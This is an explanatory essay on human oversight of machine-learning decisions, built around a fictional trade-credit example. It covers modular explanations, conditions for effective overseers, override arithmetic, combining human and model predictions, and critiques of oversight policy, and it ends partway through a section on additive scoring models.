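# Human oversight of machine learning decisions through explanations and stakeholder control

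## What it means to oversee a predictive model in a business process

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate an unknown outcome for a new one, such as whether a borrower will default. Lenders, employers, retailers and public agencies use these models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a refund or an inspection. In many of these settings, a person still makes the final decision, or watches the system and can step in. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for this arrangement, usually known as human oversight.

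A person overseeing a predictive model is only useful if they can notice a wrong output and do something about it. One proposal is to explain the model in separate parts, so that someone who knows lending or recruitment, but not machine learning, can check each part against their own knowledge and perhaps change it. Judging whether this works requires evidence, but also clear definitions of "oversee", "explain" and "change", which people use loosely. A single worked example makes these words easier to define.

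### From data to a credit line

Suppose a timber wholesaler sells to a joinery with six employees. The joinery pays 60 days after delivery, so the wholesaler is a lender as well as a supplier. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a study of the credit-scoring company Credit2B, reports that this trade credit is a bigger source of short-term finance for American firms than bank credit. The firms and amounts in this example are fictional, but the process is roughly Credit2B's.

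Every month, each supplier in the network reports what its customers owe and how overdue they are, and Credit2B pools these reports with credit bureau records, financial filings and alerts about events such as bankruptcies. A neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations, far too many for a person to follow) then classifies customers' payments as "late" or "timely", and Credit2B turns the probability of payment on time into a score from 0 to 100. A business rule converts this score into a credit line. The system works out the most that the wholesaler should be owed by a customer with this volume of trade and a perfect score, then reduces that figure according to the actual score. If the maximum is 50,000 dollars and the joinery scores 62, a proportional reduction would give a credit line of 31,000 dollars.

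The action comes last. The joinery orders $40,000 of timber, the wholesaler's software puts the order on hold because it exceeds the credit line, and somebody has to decide whether to ship it.

Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021), in *SMACE*, give two reasons for keeping the rule separate from the model. First, company policy changes faster than models do. A firm that turns cautious after a bad quarter can edit one number in a rule, whereas a model that had learned the old policy would need retraining on new data. Second, some requirements are strict, such as a minimum age for customers, and a model trained on examples handles these badly. The separation also matters for explanation. A full account of the joinery's score would explain only part of why the timber is sitting in the yard, since the score of 62 may be fair and the discount too steep.

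### Who needs to know what

A person can step in at each of the four points, though rarely the same person, and what they need to know differs.

| Step | Who is involved | What they need to know | What they might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The joinery's owner; the clerk who reports overdue invoices | Which records the system holds on the joinery, and whether they are right | Correct a record |
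| Prediction | The wholesaler's credit manager; the scoring company's data scientists | What pulled this score down; where the network goes wrong across all customers | Question one score; retrain the network |
| Rule | The finance director; the compliance officer | How many orders the rule stops, and at what cost; whether staff follow the policy | Change the discount or the limit |
| Action | The credit manager; the joinery's owner | What to do with this order, and why; what would release it | Ship, reduce or refuse; ask for a review |

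The table adapts a scheme by Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025) in *XABPs*, a paper on explaining automated business processes. In their version, a loan applicant needs a plain explanation of their own result, the employee handling the case needs to know the next task and the reason for it, and an auditor needs a record of which rules the system applied. They also point out that people ask for explanations of different things: one run of the process, the design of the process, the AI component's output, or the system's authority to act without a person.

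Lists of roles conflate what a person knows with what that person wants, as Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* after surveying earlier schemes. In some schemes, a doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they have little else in common. The researchers prefer to ask what kind of knowledge someone has (formal theory, skill with tools, personal experience), what that knowledge is about, and, separately, what the person is trying to achieve.

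This suits the credit example well. The joinery's owner may know no theory of credit risk whatever, but knows exactly why last spring's invoices went unpaid for three weeks: a large client of the joinery had gone bust. The credit manager may know it too, from a phone call. The network sees only three weeks of lateness. Some of Credit2B's real users had this sort of thing in mind when Costello and colleagues surveyed them. One wanted to account for "our relationship with the customer and specific knowledge of the business". (Only 14% of lenders replied, and most of those were satisfied with the scores.)

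### Inspecting, challenging and steering

Someone who wants to use such knowledge might be able to inspect, challenge or steer the model. Inspecting means seeing what information the model used and how. Challenging means disputing one output, which may lead to an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation in that case. Steering means changing how the model handles future cases.

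Credit2B's users got a tool for the second of these. Costello and colleagues designed a slider that showed the recommended credit line, which the lender could drag up or down. The wholesaler's credit manager could use it to raise the joinery's line to 40,000 dollars. But if the manager suspected that the network marked down every small workshop for slow payment in winter, the slider could correct them only one at a time, and the average lender in the study had more than 7,000 customers. Steering would mean changing the discount for the whole group, changing the part of the model that deals with lateness, or getting the scoring company to retrain the model.

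The manager can move the slider without learning how the model arrived at 62, which makes it hard to judge what a good override would be. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that when a model is a black box, meaning that it is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps it secret, nobody can tell how far a piece of outside information should move the score. If the joinery's late payments had a one-off cause, the right correction depends on how many points the model deducted for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks it possible that many of them do not know it is missing.

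### What an explanation can be

Before 2017, Credit2B computed its score as a weighted sum of a few hand-picked elements. That is about as simple as an interpretable model gets, because anyone who can see the weights can see how the model produces a score. The neural network that replaced it cannot be read this way, so a separate method has to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation.

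Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations on principle. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model nine times out of ten, the user can't tell which tenth of cases it gets wrong. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. If a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, an explanation may wrongly indicate that it uses race, because race correlates with both. Similarly, an explanation might attribute the joinery's result to its postcode when the network had used only payment history, and the credit manager would then dispute the wrong factor.

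The case for using black boxes and explaining them, rather than using readable models, rests on accuracy. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) accept that readable models are easier to describe correctly, but note that restricting a model's form can make its predictions worse when the underlying pattern is complex. Rudin replies that the difference is often negligible for tables of meaningful data, which is what most businesses have. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by finding and repairing faults in the data, which they could do because the results were readable. Credit2B's figures do not settle the question for trade credit, because its network's 30% improvement in accuracy was measured against large competitors' models, not a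 readable model trained on the same data.

Explanations also differ in scope. The joinery's owner wants to know why this score is 62 and needs a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. The finance director wants to know how lateness affects scores in general and needs a global explanation, which covers the whole model. Neither explanation can replace the other, because a feature that hardly matters on average can decide a particular case if its effect depends on the values of the other features.

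That leaves modularity. Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making independently of the rest. Imagine that the joinery's score were a sum: 70 to start with, minus 14 for late payments, minus 6 for a short trading history, plus 12 for steady orders, which makes 62. The credit manager could look at the minus 14 alone, recognise last spring's trouble, and object to that item without having to form a view on anything else. A family of models called generalised additive models has this shape. In the version that Murdoch and colleagues discuss,

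$$s = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{1,2}(x_1, x_2) + \dots$$

Here, $s$ is the expected outcome, expressed on a scale where effects add up, and $b$ is the starting value. Each term with one input, such as $f_1$, is a curve, and each term with two inputs, such as $f_{1,2}$, is a map of how those inputs act together. A person can look at the curves and maps one by one.

In their best-known example, researchers fitted a model of this kind to 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and one term showed asthma lowering the risk. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma had survived because they received aggressive care, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have taken that care away. Testing the model's accuracy on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the records did contain the pattern. Someone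 who knew medicine had to examine the asthma term to find it.

An explanation can be divided into parts even when the model cannot. People tend to explain things in several small statements, each of which the listener can understand without breaking it down further. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues argue that explanations of models should work the same way instead of presenting scores for every feature at once. The parts can also be the conditions of a rule. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example "Approve if Salary > 50k AND Age > 24", but warns that long sets of rules become unreadable.

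Users can steer a modular interpretable model by editing the components they see on the screen, because those components compute the score and an edit changes the next customer's result. Editing a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model unless someone has built a way to feed the correction back into it.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, offers a working definition of human oversight. In this account, oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

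Oversight must be deliberate, so a credit manager who happens to notice an odd score is not an overseer until the wholesaler has assigned the job and trained the manager for it. Oversight is also measured by its effect on harm, so signing every held order does not help if the same orders stay wrongly on hold. The same person may both use the model and oversee it, as the credit manager does here.

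Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage, as when the manager releases the joinery's order. Systemic oversight covers many cases over weeks or months. An analyst might find that small workshops keep hitting their limits and then paying on time, and have the rule changed or the model retrained. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and can also lead to an instruction to retrain. Overriding therefore belongs mostly to the first layer and steering to the other two, but the people working in each layer need to share information. If nobody collects the manager's overrides, the analyst has little evidence to work from and the same mistake recurs.

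They also set out three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- *Handover*: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the joinery is so new that there is no payment history to score.
- *Error detection*: a person spots that an output is wrong, say because another firm's bankruptcy is sitting in the joinery's file, and decides whether to override it.
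- *Synergy*: the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, to the point where the two together do better than either would separately (also called complementarity).

The last is by far the hardest, because it includes the errors that overseers introduce. A manager who corrects the model's error on the joinery can still leave the wholesaler worse off by also raising the credit lines of five customers who then default. Not every process needs the same effort. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that oversight should be proportionate to the risk for individuals and society.

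### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that four conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a person to be an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

**Causal power** is the power to make enough difference to the system or its effects. Some lenders in the Credit2B network had to follow the recommended credit line strictly, while others could depart from it within limits without a senior manager's approval. A credit manager in the first group could not stop the joinery's order from failing. Sterz and colleagues warn in particular against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In an office, a comment box that nobody reads would also be a pseudo-option. An unattractive option, like spending a morning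 persuading the finance director, is still real. The EDPS would go a little further and have operators be able to act without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of its guidance.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the decision situation. The manager does not need to understand neural networks, but does need to know roughly what the score reflects, what it leaves out, and what raising the cutoff will do. Epistemic access also takes time. Spending one minute a month on each of 7,000 customers would take about 117 hours, so in practice somebody has to choose which cases to review.

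**Self-control** means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. A reliable model makes the problem worse, because after months of sensible scores it is rational to attend to something else. The manager may then drift into approving whatever appears on the screen, which psychologists call automation bias.

**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Costello and colleagues list three reasons why a lender might depart from a score: private information, competition for the customer, and gut instinct or bias. Only the first clearly serves oversight. A manager whose bonus depends on sales has a motive to raise the joinery's credit line whatever the risk, and one who must write a report after every override has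 a motive to leave a wrong score alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes better job design, which can help with motivation, but not if the overseer means harm.

All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. This limits what explanations can do. Sterz and colleagues list making a system more understandable only as an aid to epistemic access, whereas options to intervene add causal power, and a system that overseers can adapt may supply both. On that basis, a modular explanation that people can only read meets at most one of the four conditions, and one whose parts they can change might meet two.

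Sterz and colleagues also require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. A manager who cannot depart from the score, or cannot know what is wrong with it, is therefore not to blame for the outcome, even if the job description makes them responsible. People in this position seem to feel this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

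The four conditions are an analysis of a concept and do not specify how much causal power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given job. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. As a result, a company could conclude that it meets all four conditions without knowing whether its overseers catch errors.

### Which evidence answers which question

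Finding out whether oversight works in practice requires studying people at work, or at least in a laboratory, and the available studies answer different questions. Formal arguments like that of Sterz and colleagues can show that an arrangement cannot succeed, for instance because the overseer has no real option to intervene, but not how often overseers fail when they do have one. Researchers who build models can measure how accurate a readable model is, or how faithfully an explanation reflects the workings of a black-box model, but these tests often involve no users.

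In a laboratory experiment, researchers know which of the model's outputs are wrong, so they can count how many a person catches with and without an explanation. But the stakes are usually artificial, and the participants often are not the people who would do the job. Field experiments give up some of that control to observe real decisions. Costello and colleagues gave the slider to a random half of 428 lenders and tracked their customers' payments. This design can show whether discretion improved lending in that setting over a few months, but not the effect of any single override.

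Company records cover more decisions and longer periods. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a lender's loan files to estimate what loan officers added to profits beyond the AI's recommendations. Officers added more when they collected and used more soft information, the kind that does not fit in a database. The loans were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the pattern. Surveys and interviews are the best source on whether overseers have the time, authority and motivation that the four conditions require, but they depend on people answering candidly. Court rulings and official inquiries show in detail how oversight failed in a particular organisation and who was held accountable. Because they start from cases that went wrong, they cannot show how common such failures are.

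## Should a person decide at all? The arguments and the arithmetic

The timber wholesaler could avoid the problem of oversight by basing each decision on the score alone. Its software would approve every order within the credit line and refuse every order above it, leaving the credit manager free for other work. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether an organisation loses anything by doing this, and more recent work in economics and computer science has made the question more precise.

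### What a person adds

The manager may have information that the model lacks. In an example from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), an emergency room risk score may draw only on structured records, while the doctor can examine the patient. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives the examples of a hiring manager who notices things about an applicant that are not on the CV and a lorry driver who copes with an unusual arrangement of roadworks. Better data collection would close some of these gaps, but it would still miss facts that nobody expected to matter.

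A model also estimates only one thing, while the wholesaler has several aims: it wants customers to pay on time, but also to keep the promising ones and treat similar firms alike. To hand over the decision entirely, it would have to write down all its aims, and how much each one counts, in a form a computer can use. Few firms could do that.

A slump in house building or a new kind of customer can also make the patterns a model has learned out of date. The model will go on producing scores as before, but a person might notice the change.

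The last argument does not depend on accuracy, so it could justify keeping an official who predicts slightly worse than a model. A customer who is refused credit may want an answer from somebody who could have decided otherwise. Green (2021) makes a related point about courts and welfare offices in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Officials there apply policies with conflicting goals to people whose circumstances no rule anticipated, and those people expect a decision that responds to their situation.

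### The case for the rule

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether experts or simple formulas predict human behaviour better. The formulas did very well by comparison. Decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies. It found the "mechanical" method, a fixed procedure such as an equation, "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the "clinical" method, informal human judgement.

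In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour. They found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgment, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The formula had no substantial lead in more than half of the studies, but a formula that only matches an expert is still far cheaper to run.

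Consistency is part of the explanation. A formula always gives the same file the same score. A manager who weighs late payments heavily one day and lightly the next adds random error, even if the average weight is perfect. People also use discretion for their own purposes. Athey and colleagues mention a driver who takes a route past a friend's town for lunch, and a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender.

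These studies compare a person with a rule, whereas decision support combines the two, and the combination often does not outperform the better one alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that when the model is more accurate than the person, people who use it tend to do better than they would alone but worse than the model would alone. It calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article suggests that people underestimate the model, and that the person responsible for a decision feels a need to contribute. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, sees a puzzle for lawyers in the legal impulse to require a person in the loop while evidence for automation accumulates in health care, transport and finance.

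The two cases are compatible. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms often outperform people on average, and that people often have access to more information. One can calculate whether people's extra information makes up for their extra mistakes.

### When an override helps

Take a decision with two options, ship or refuse. The model chooses wrongly in a share $p$ of cases. The overseer overrides a share $h$ of the model's errors and a share $f$ of its correct outputs. With only two options, every override of an error fixes it, and every override of a correct output creates a new error. So the final error rate is

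$$p(1-h) + (1-p)f$$

The first term is the errors that the overseer missed and the second is the errors that the overseer introduced. The total is lower than $p$ only if $ph$ is greater than $(1-p)f$, which means

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 orders.

| Model's error rate ($p$) | Errors overridden ($h$) | Correct outputs overridden ($f$) | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Final error rate |
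|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 14% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 | 1.98% |

For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, $h/f$ must exceed 9. The overseer in the first row has a ratio of 10 and so removes slightly more errors than they add. The overseer in the second row is a little more suspicious of correct outputs, which lowers the ratio to 5, and they add more errors than they remove. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the ratio must exceed 49. The first row's overseer, with the same skill, would almost triple this model's errors. Even someone who caught all 20 of its errors would have to spoil fewer than 20 of its 980 correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

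Improving a model therefore makes it harder to oversee usefully. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the ratio the overseer needs. The remaining errors are probably less obvious, and experiments suggest that people pay less attention as models improve. Green adds, from older research on automation, that firms adopt a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check its work, which is harder than their previous job.

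The inequality also casts doubt on a common test of whether oversight is real. According to Green, European and British data protection bodies warn in their guidance that decisions should count as fully automated if staff agree with a model too often. This gives organisations a reason to want staff to override the model. But if a model is wrong in 2% of cases, an overseer who overrides more than 4% of its outputs must introduce more errors than they fix, because at most 2% of the outputs need correcting.

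Two things can still justify having a human overseer. One is that errors differ in cost. Suppose the manager reviews only the orders that the model would ship, and 2% of those would go unpaid. Blocking a bad order saves $40,000 of timber, while blocking a good one loses $4,000 of profit. The manager then breaks even with ten mistaken blocks for each correct one, so the required ratio falls from 49 to 4.9.

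The other is that models are more reliable on some cases than on others. If 50 of the 1,000 orders come from new customers and include 10 of the 20 errors, the error rate among them is 20% and the required ratio is only 4, compared with 94 for the other 950 orders. The manager should review the new customers' orders and leave the rest to the model.

Either way, the wholesaler needs to know its own $p$, $h$ and $f$. This is difficult because if the manager refuses an order, nobody finds out whether the customer would have paid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

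### Cases that the model cannot tell apart

Alur and colleagues offer a systematic way to find the cases where a person can help. The firm first chooses a set of models it could realistically use, such as every model of a certain type that runs on payment records. It then sorts past cases into groups within which none of those models can predict who will pay. The joinery might be grouped with 200 other small workshops that have similar records. Finally, the firm checks whether the credit manager's predictions for these customers at the time track who paid. If they do, the manager is using something that no model in the set can extract.

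The main theorem puts a figure on the gain. Within each group, the firm fits a straight line that converts the expert's predictions into estimates of the outcome. Then, for every model in the set,

$$\text{error of the fitted line} + 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 \;\le\; \text{error of the model} + 2\alpha$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's prediction, and the errors are average squared errors within the group. $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which measures how closely prediction and outcome move together, and $\alpha$ is a small allowance for imperfect sorting. An expert whose predictions are unrelated to the outcomes gets a weight of zero, so the method uses human predictions only where they add information.

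*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) had already made the point that the expert need not be better than the model overall. In one of the tests by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape room and guessed whether they had escaped. The most accurate guessers were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model. Their guesses still helped predict the outcome among photographs that the model scored alike.

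The main test used 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct diagnosis. Overall, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) whom every algorithm diagnosed with atelectasis, all three radiologists' judgements correlated better with the correct diagnosis than any algorithm's did.

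This is a weaker result than it sounds. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients in the group who had the condition and 42 who did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but also cleared 17 of the 106. With a veto over the algorithms, this radiologist would have cut the errors from 42 to 41. A second would have fixed 20 and introduced 29. Their judgements did carry information, but the theorem promises a better *estimate* from combining that information with the model's. It does not promise that the person should have the last word. (The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a doctor with the patient in the room might add more.)

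If the credit manager's knowledge works the same way, the wholesaler may do better to record the manager's opinion as an input to the score than to let the manager overrule the score.

The theorem assumes a single, well-defined measure of error, a population of cases that stays the same, and predictions that do not influence outcomes. The last assumption is reasonable for an X-ray, since a diagnosis does not change whether the lung has already collapsed, but doubtful for trade credit, where cutting a small firm's credit line can itself push the firm into trouble. The method also needs a history of predictions and outcomes, so it cannot use an expert's unrecorded hunches.

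### Why no combining rule is safe

Many firms have no such history. They show the manager a probability and hope the manager uses it well. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this carries an unavoidable risk, even with an unusually good manager.

In Peng and colleagues' set-up, a person and a model each estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer will pay. Both are calibrated, meaning that of the customers either one gives an 80% chance of paying, 80% pay. A fixed rule makes a decision from these two probabilities alone, for example by averaging them or following whichever party is more confident. The rule only has to be at least as accurate as the *worse* of the two parties. The only rules that can guarantee this are those that, in effect, always follow the same party.

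A fictional set of 20 customers shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. The rule here is to follow whoever is more confident.

| Customers | Model's estimate | Manager's estimate | What happens | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | All pay | Ship (right) |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | None pays | Ship (wrong) |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | None pays | Ship (wrong) |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Both pay | Refuse (wrong) |

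The model and the manager are both calibrated. Of the 15 customers to whom the model gives an 80% chance of paying, 12 pay, and of the five to whom it gives a 40% chance, two pay. The manager's figures are the same. Each would decide 15 of the 20 cases correctly alone, but together they get only 12 right. Averaging their estimates also gives 12 correct decisions.

Anyone who had kept records would see that customers on whom the two disagree never pay. Refusing those customers would bring the score to 18 out of 20. The rule does not account for how the two sets of predictions relate to each other, and calibration does not provide that information. Peng and colleagues use this gap in their proof. For any rule that sometimes departs from each party, they construct a situation in which the departures are mistakes.

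The one exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. This suggests a division of labour in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes, such as another firm's bankruptcy recorded in the joinery's file. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a calibrated manager is right in 95% of all the cases where they feel 95% sure, but may be right much less often in those where the model disagrees.

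Otherwise, a firm needs either data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes, or predictions that are independent. Independence is why a majority of jurors can be more reliable than any one of them, but a manager and a model that use the same file may make the same errors.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that combinations usually fail, and a given firm's customers may be nothing like those in the table. It also covers only rules whose only inputs are the two probabilities. A manager who can see that 14 of the joinery's lost points come from last spring's invoices has more information than that. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a modular explanation could help, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

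### What authority does to effort

Athey and colleagues treat the overseer's skill, which has been fixed so far, as a choice. In their economic model, a firm decides whether a person or an AI gets the final say. The person can work to find out which option is best, and the AI finds out with probability $E$ at no extra cost. The one without the final say reports what it found, and the other decides.

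The person and the firm want slightly different things. The person's favourite option is worth only a fraction $\alpha$ of the best result to the firm, and the AI's choice is worth a fraction $\beta$ of their own favourite to the person. If $b$ is what the person gains from getting their favourite, the benefit of a little more effort is

- $(1-E\beta)\,b$ when the person has authority, and
- $(1-E)\,b$ when the AI has authority.

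The second expression is never larger than the first. When the AI decides, a person's work is wasted whenever the AI also finds an answer, so they are tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". But both expressions shrink as $E$ grows. A better AI makes people work less even if they keep the final say, because they can fall back on its answer.

This can leave the firm worse off. In the simplest version of the model, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the person is equally happy with the AI's choice. Working alone, the person makes a full effort and the firm gets 0.9 of the best possible result. If the firm adds an AI that finds the answer half the time, the person's effort halves. The firm then gets 0.70 if the person has authority and about 0.73 if the AI does. The AI has to find the answer about 89% of the time before the firm gains anything.

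Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or even an "antagonistic" one that is biased towards options staff dislike, so that staff do their own research. If the AI is good enough, or if staff interests differ enough from the firm's, the firm should let the AI decide instead.

The model assumes that each side can prove what it found, and that the AI's objective matches the firm's unless somebody has biased it. It also leaves out customers, although a lender that weakened its scoring model to keep its managers attentive would harm some of its borrowers.

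### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green extends the argument from single decisions to policy, drawing on 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress staff discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Judges, for instance, often override risk scores to detain people whose scores favor release.

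The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that oversight that does not work makes bad systems easier to adopt when everyone believes it works. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

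Green argues that an algorithm people trust only if staff override it often should be repaired or abandoned. The override arithmetic gives this some support, because oversight can help most when the model is poor, and a sufficiently poor model should not be in use. But good models may also need overseers, because a model that is excellent overall can still be bad with some groups, such as new customers.

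Oversight can also shift blame onto the human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, even though that operator may have had little control over what happened.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They did so because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full. The press blamed human error. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was disabled while it drove itself.

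Elish does not claim that operators are never at fault, or that they always get the blame. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software, because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

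Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

This weakens the argument that a person should decide so that someone can answer for the decision. The wholesaler can put the credit manager's name on every approval, but when the manager has 7,000 customers and a minute for each, the name is weak evidence of who controlled the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures often outside their control.

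Green's remedy is to make institutions justify a system before anyone has to oversee it. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the tool. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make things worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Those tests would start with laypeople in a laboratory, move on to practitioners, and continue as monitoring after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case.

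A private lender could copy most of this. It could test how its own managers work with a score before relying on them to correct it. Public approval has no obvious counterpart in a company, though a regulator might fill part of that role.

Sterz and colleagues read the evidence differently from Green. They call the findings mixed and cite cases in which operators caught automated errors. They also point to designs that make the person's job easier. In one, the model proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has one member, the decision is automatic, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. Green also accepts that better design could bring some improvement, and mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode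 many of an algorithm's errors. The In-Mind article, despite its discouraging evidence, still favors keeping people involved, since removing them would permanently hold performance at the model's level.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object more specifically to the habit of adding a person to make up for whatever the algorithm does badly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering exercise of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want policymakers to choose the person's role. A credit manager whose role is to correct errors has to meet the ratio that the arithmetic requires. If the role is instead to hear the joinery's objection, get a wrong record fixed and explain the refusal, the manager could do it well without ever overriding a score.

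## How modular explanations are built, and when their parts can be trusted

A credit manager can check one part of a modular explanation separately only if that part means the same thing on its own as it does inside the model. Whether it does depends much more on how the model computes its answer than on how a screen displays it.

Engineers also use the word "modular" in two senses that don't guarantee people can inspect how a model works. *Towards Modular Machine Learning Solution Development* (Menik and Ramaswamy, 2023) uses it for a system assembled from replaceable models, such as one that translates Spanish product reviews into English and another that rates the English text. A person can read the intermediate translation unless an engineer compresses the two models into one faster network. In *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022), the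 interchangeable parts belong to the explanation software, and the model may be a black box.

### A score that is a sum

In the additive formula given earlier, the baseline, the curves and any pairwise terms (the maps of two inputs acting together) add up to $s$. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, $s$ is the log-odds:

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the parts can be added without pushing the probability above 100%. One way to build such a model is to divide each input into ranges and have a training procedure assign each range the points that best fit past defaults. Plotting the points gives the curve. The modeller then adds a pairwise term only where it improves the predictions enough to justify another map for people to read.

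Here is an invented estimate for the joinery, with three inputs and no pairwise terms. Positive numbers mean more risk.

| Part | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
| Payment history | +0.9 |
| Debt | +0.6 |
| Stability of orders | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.8 |

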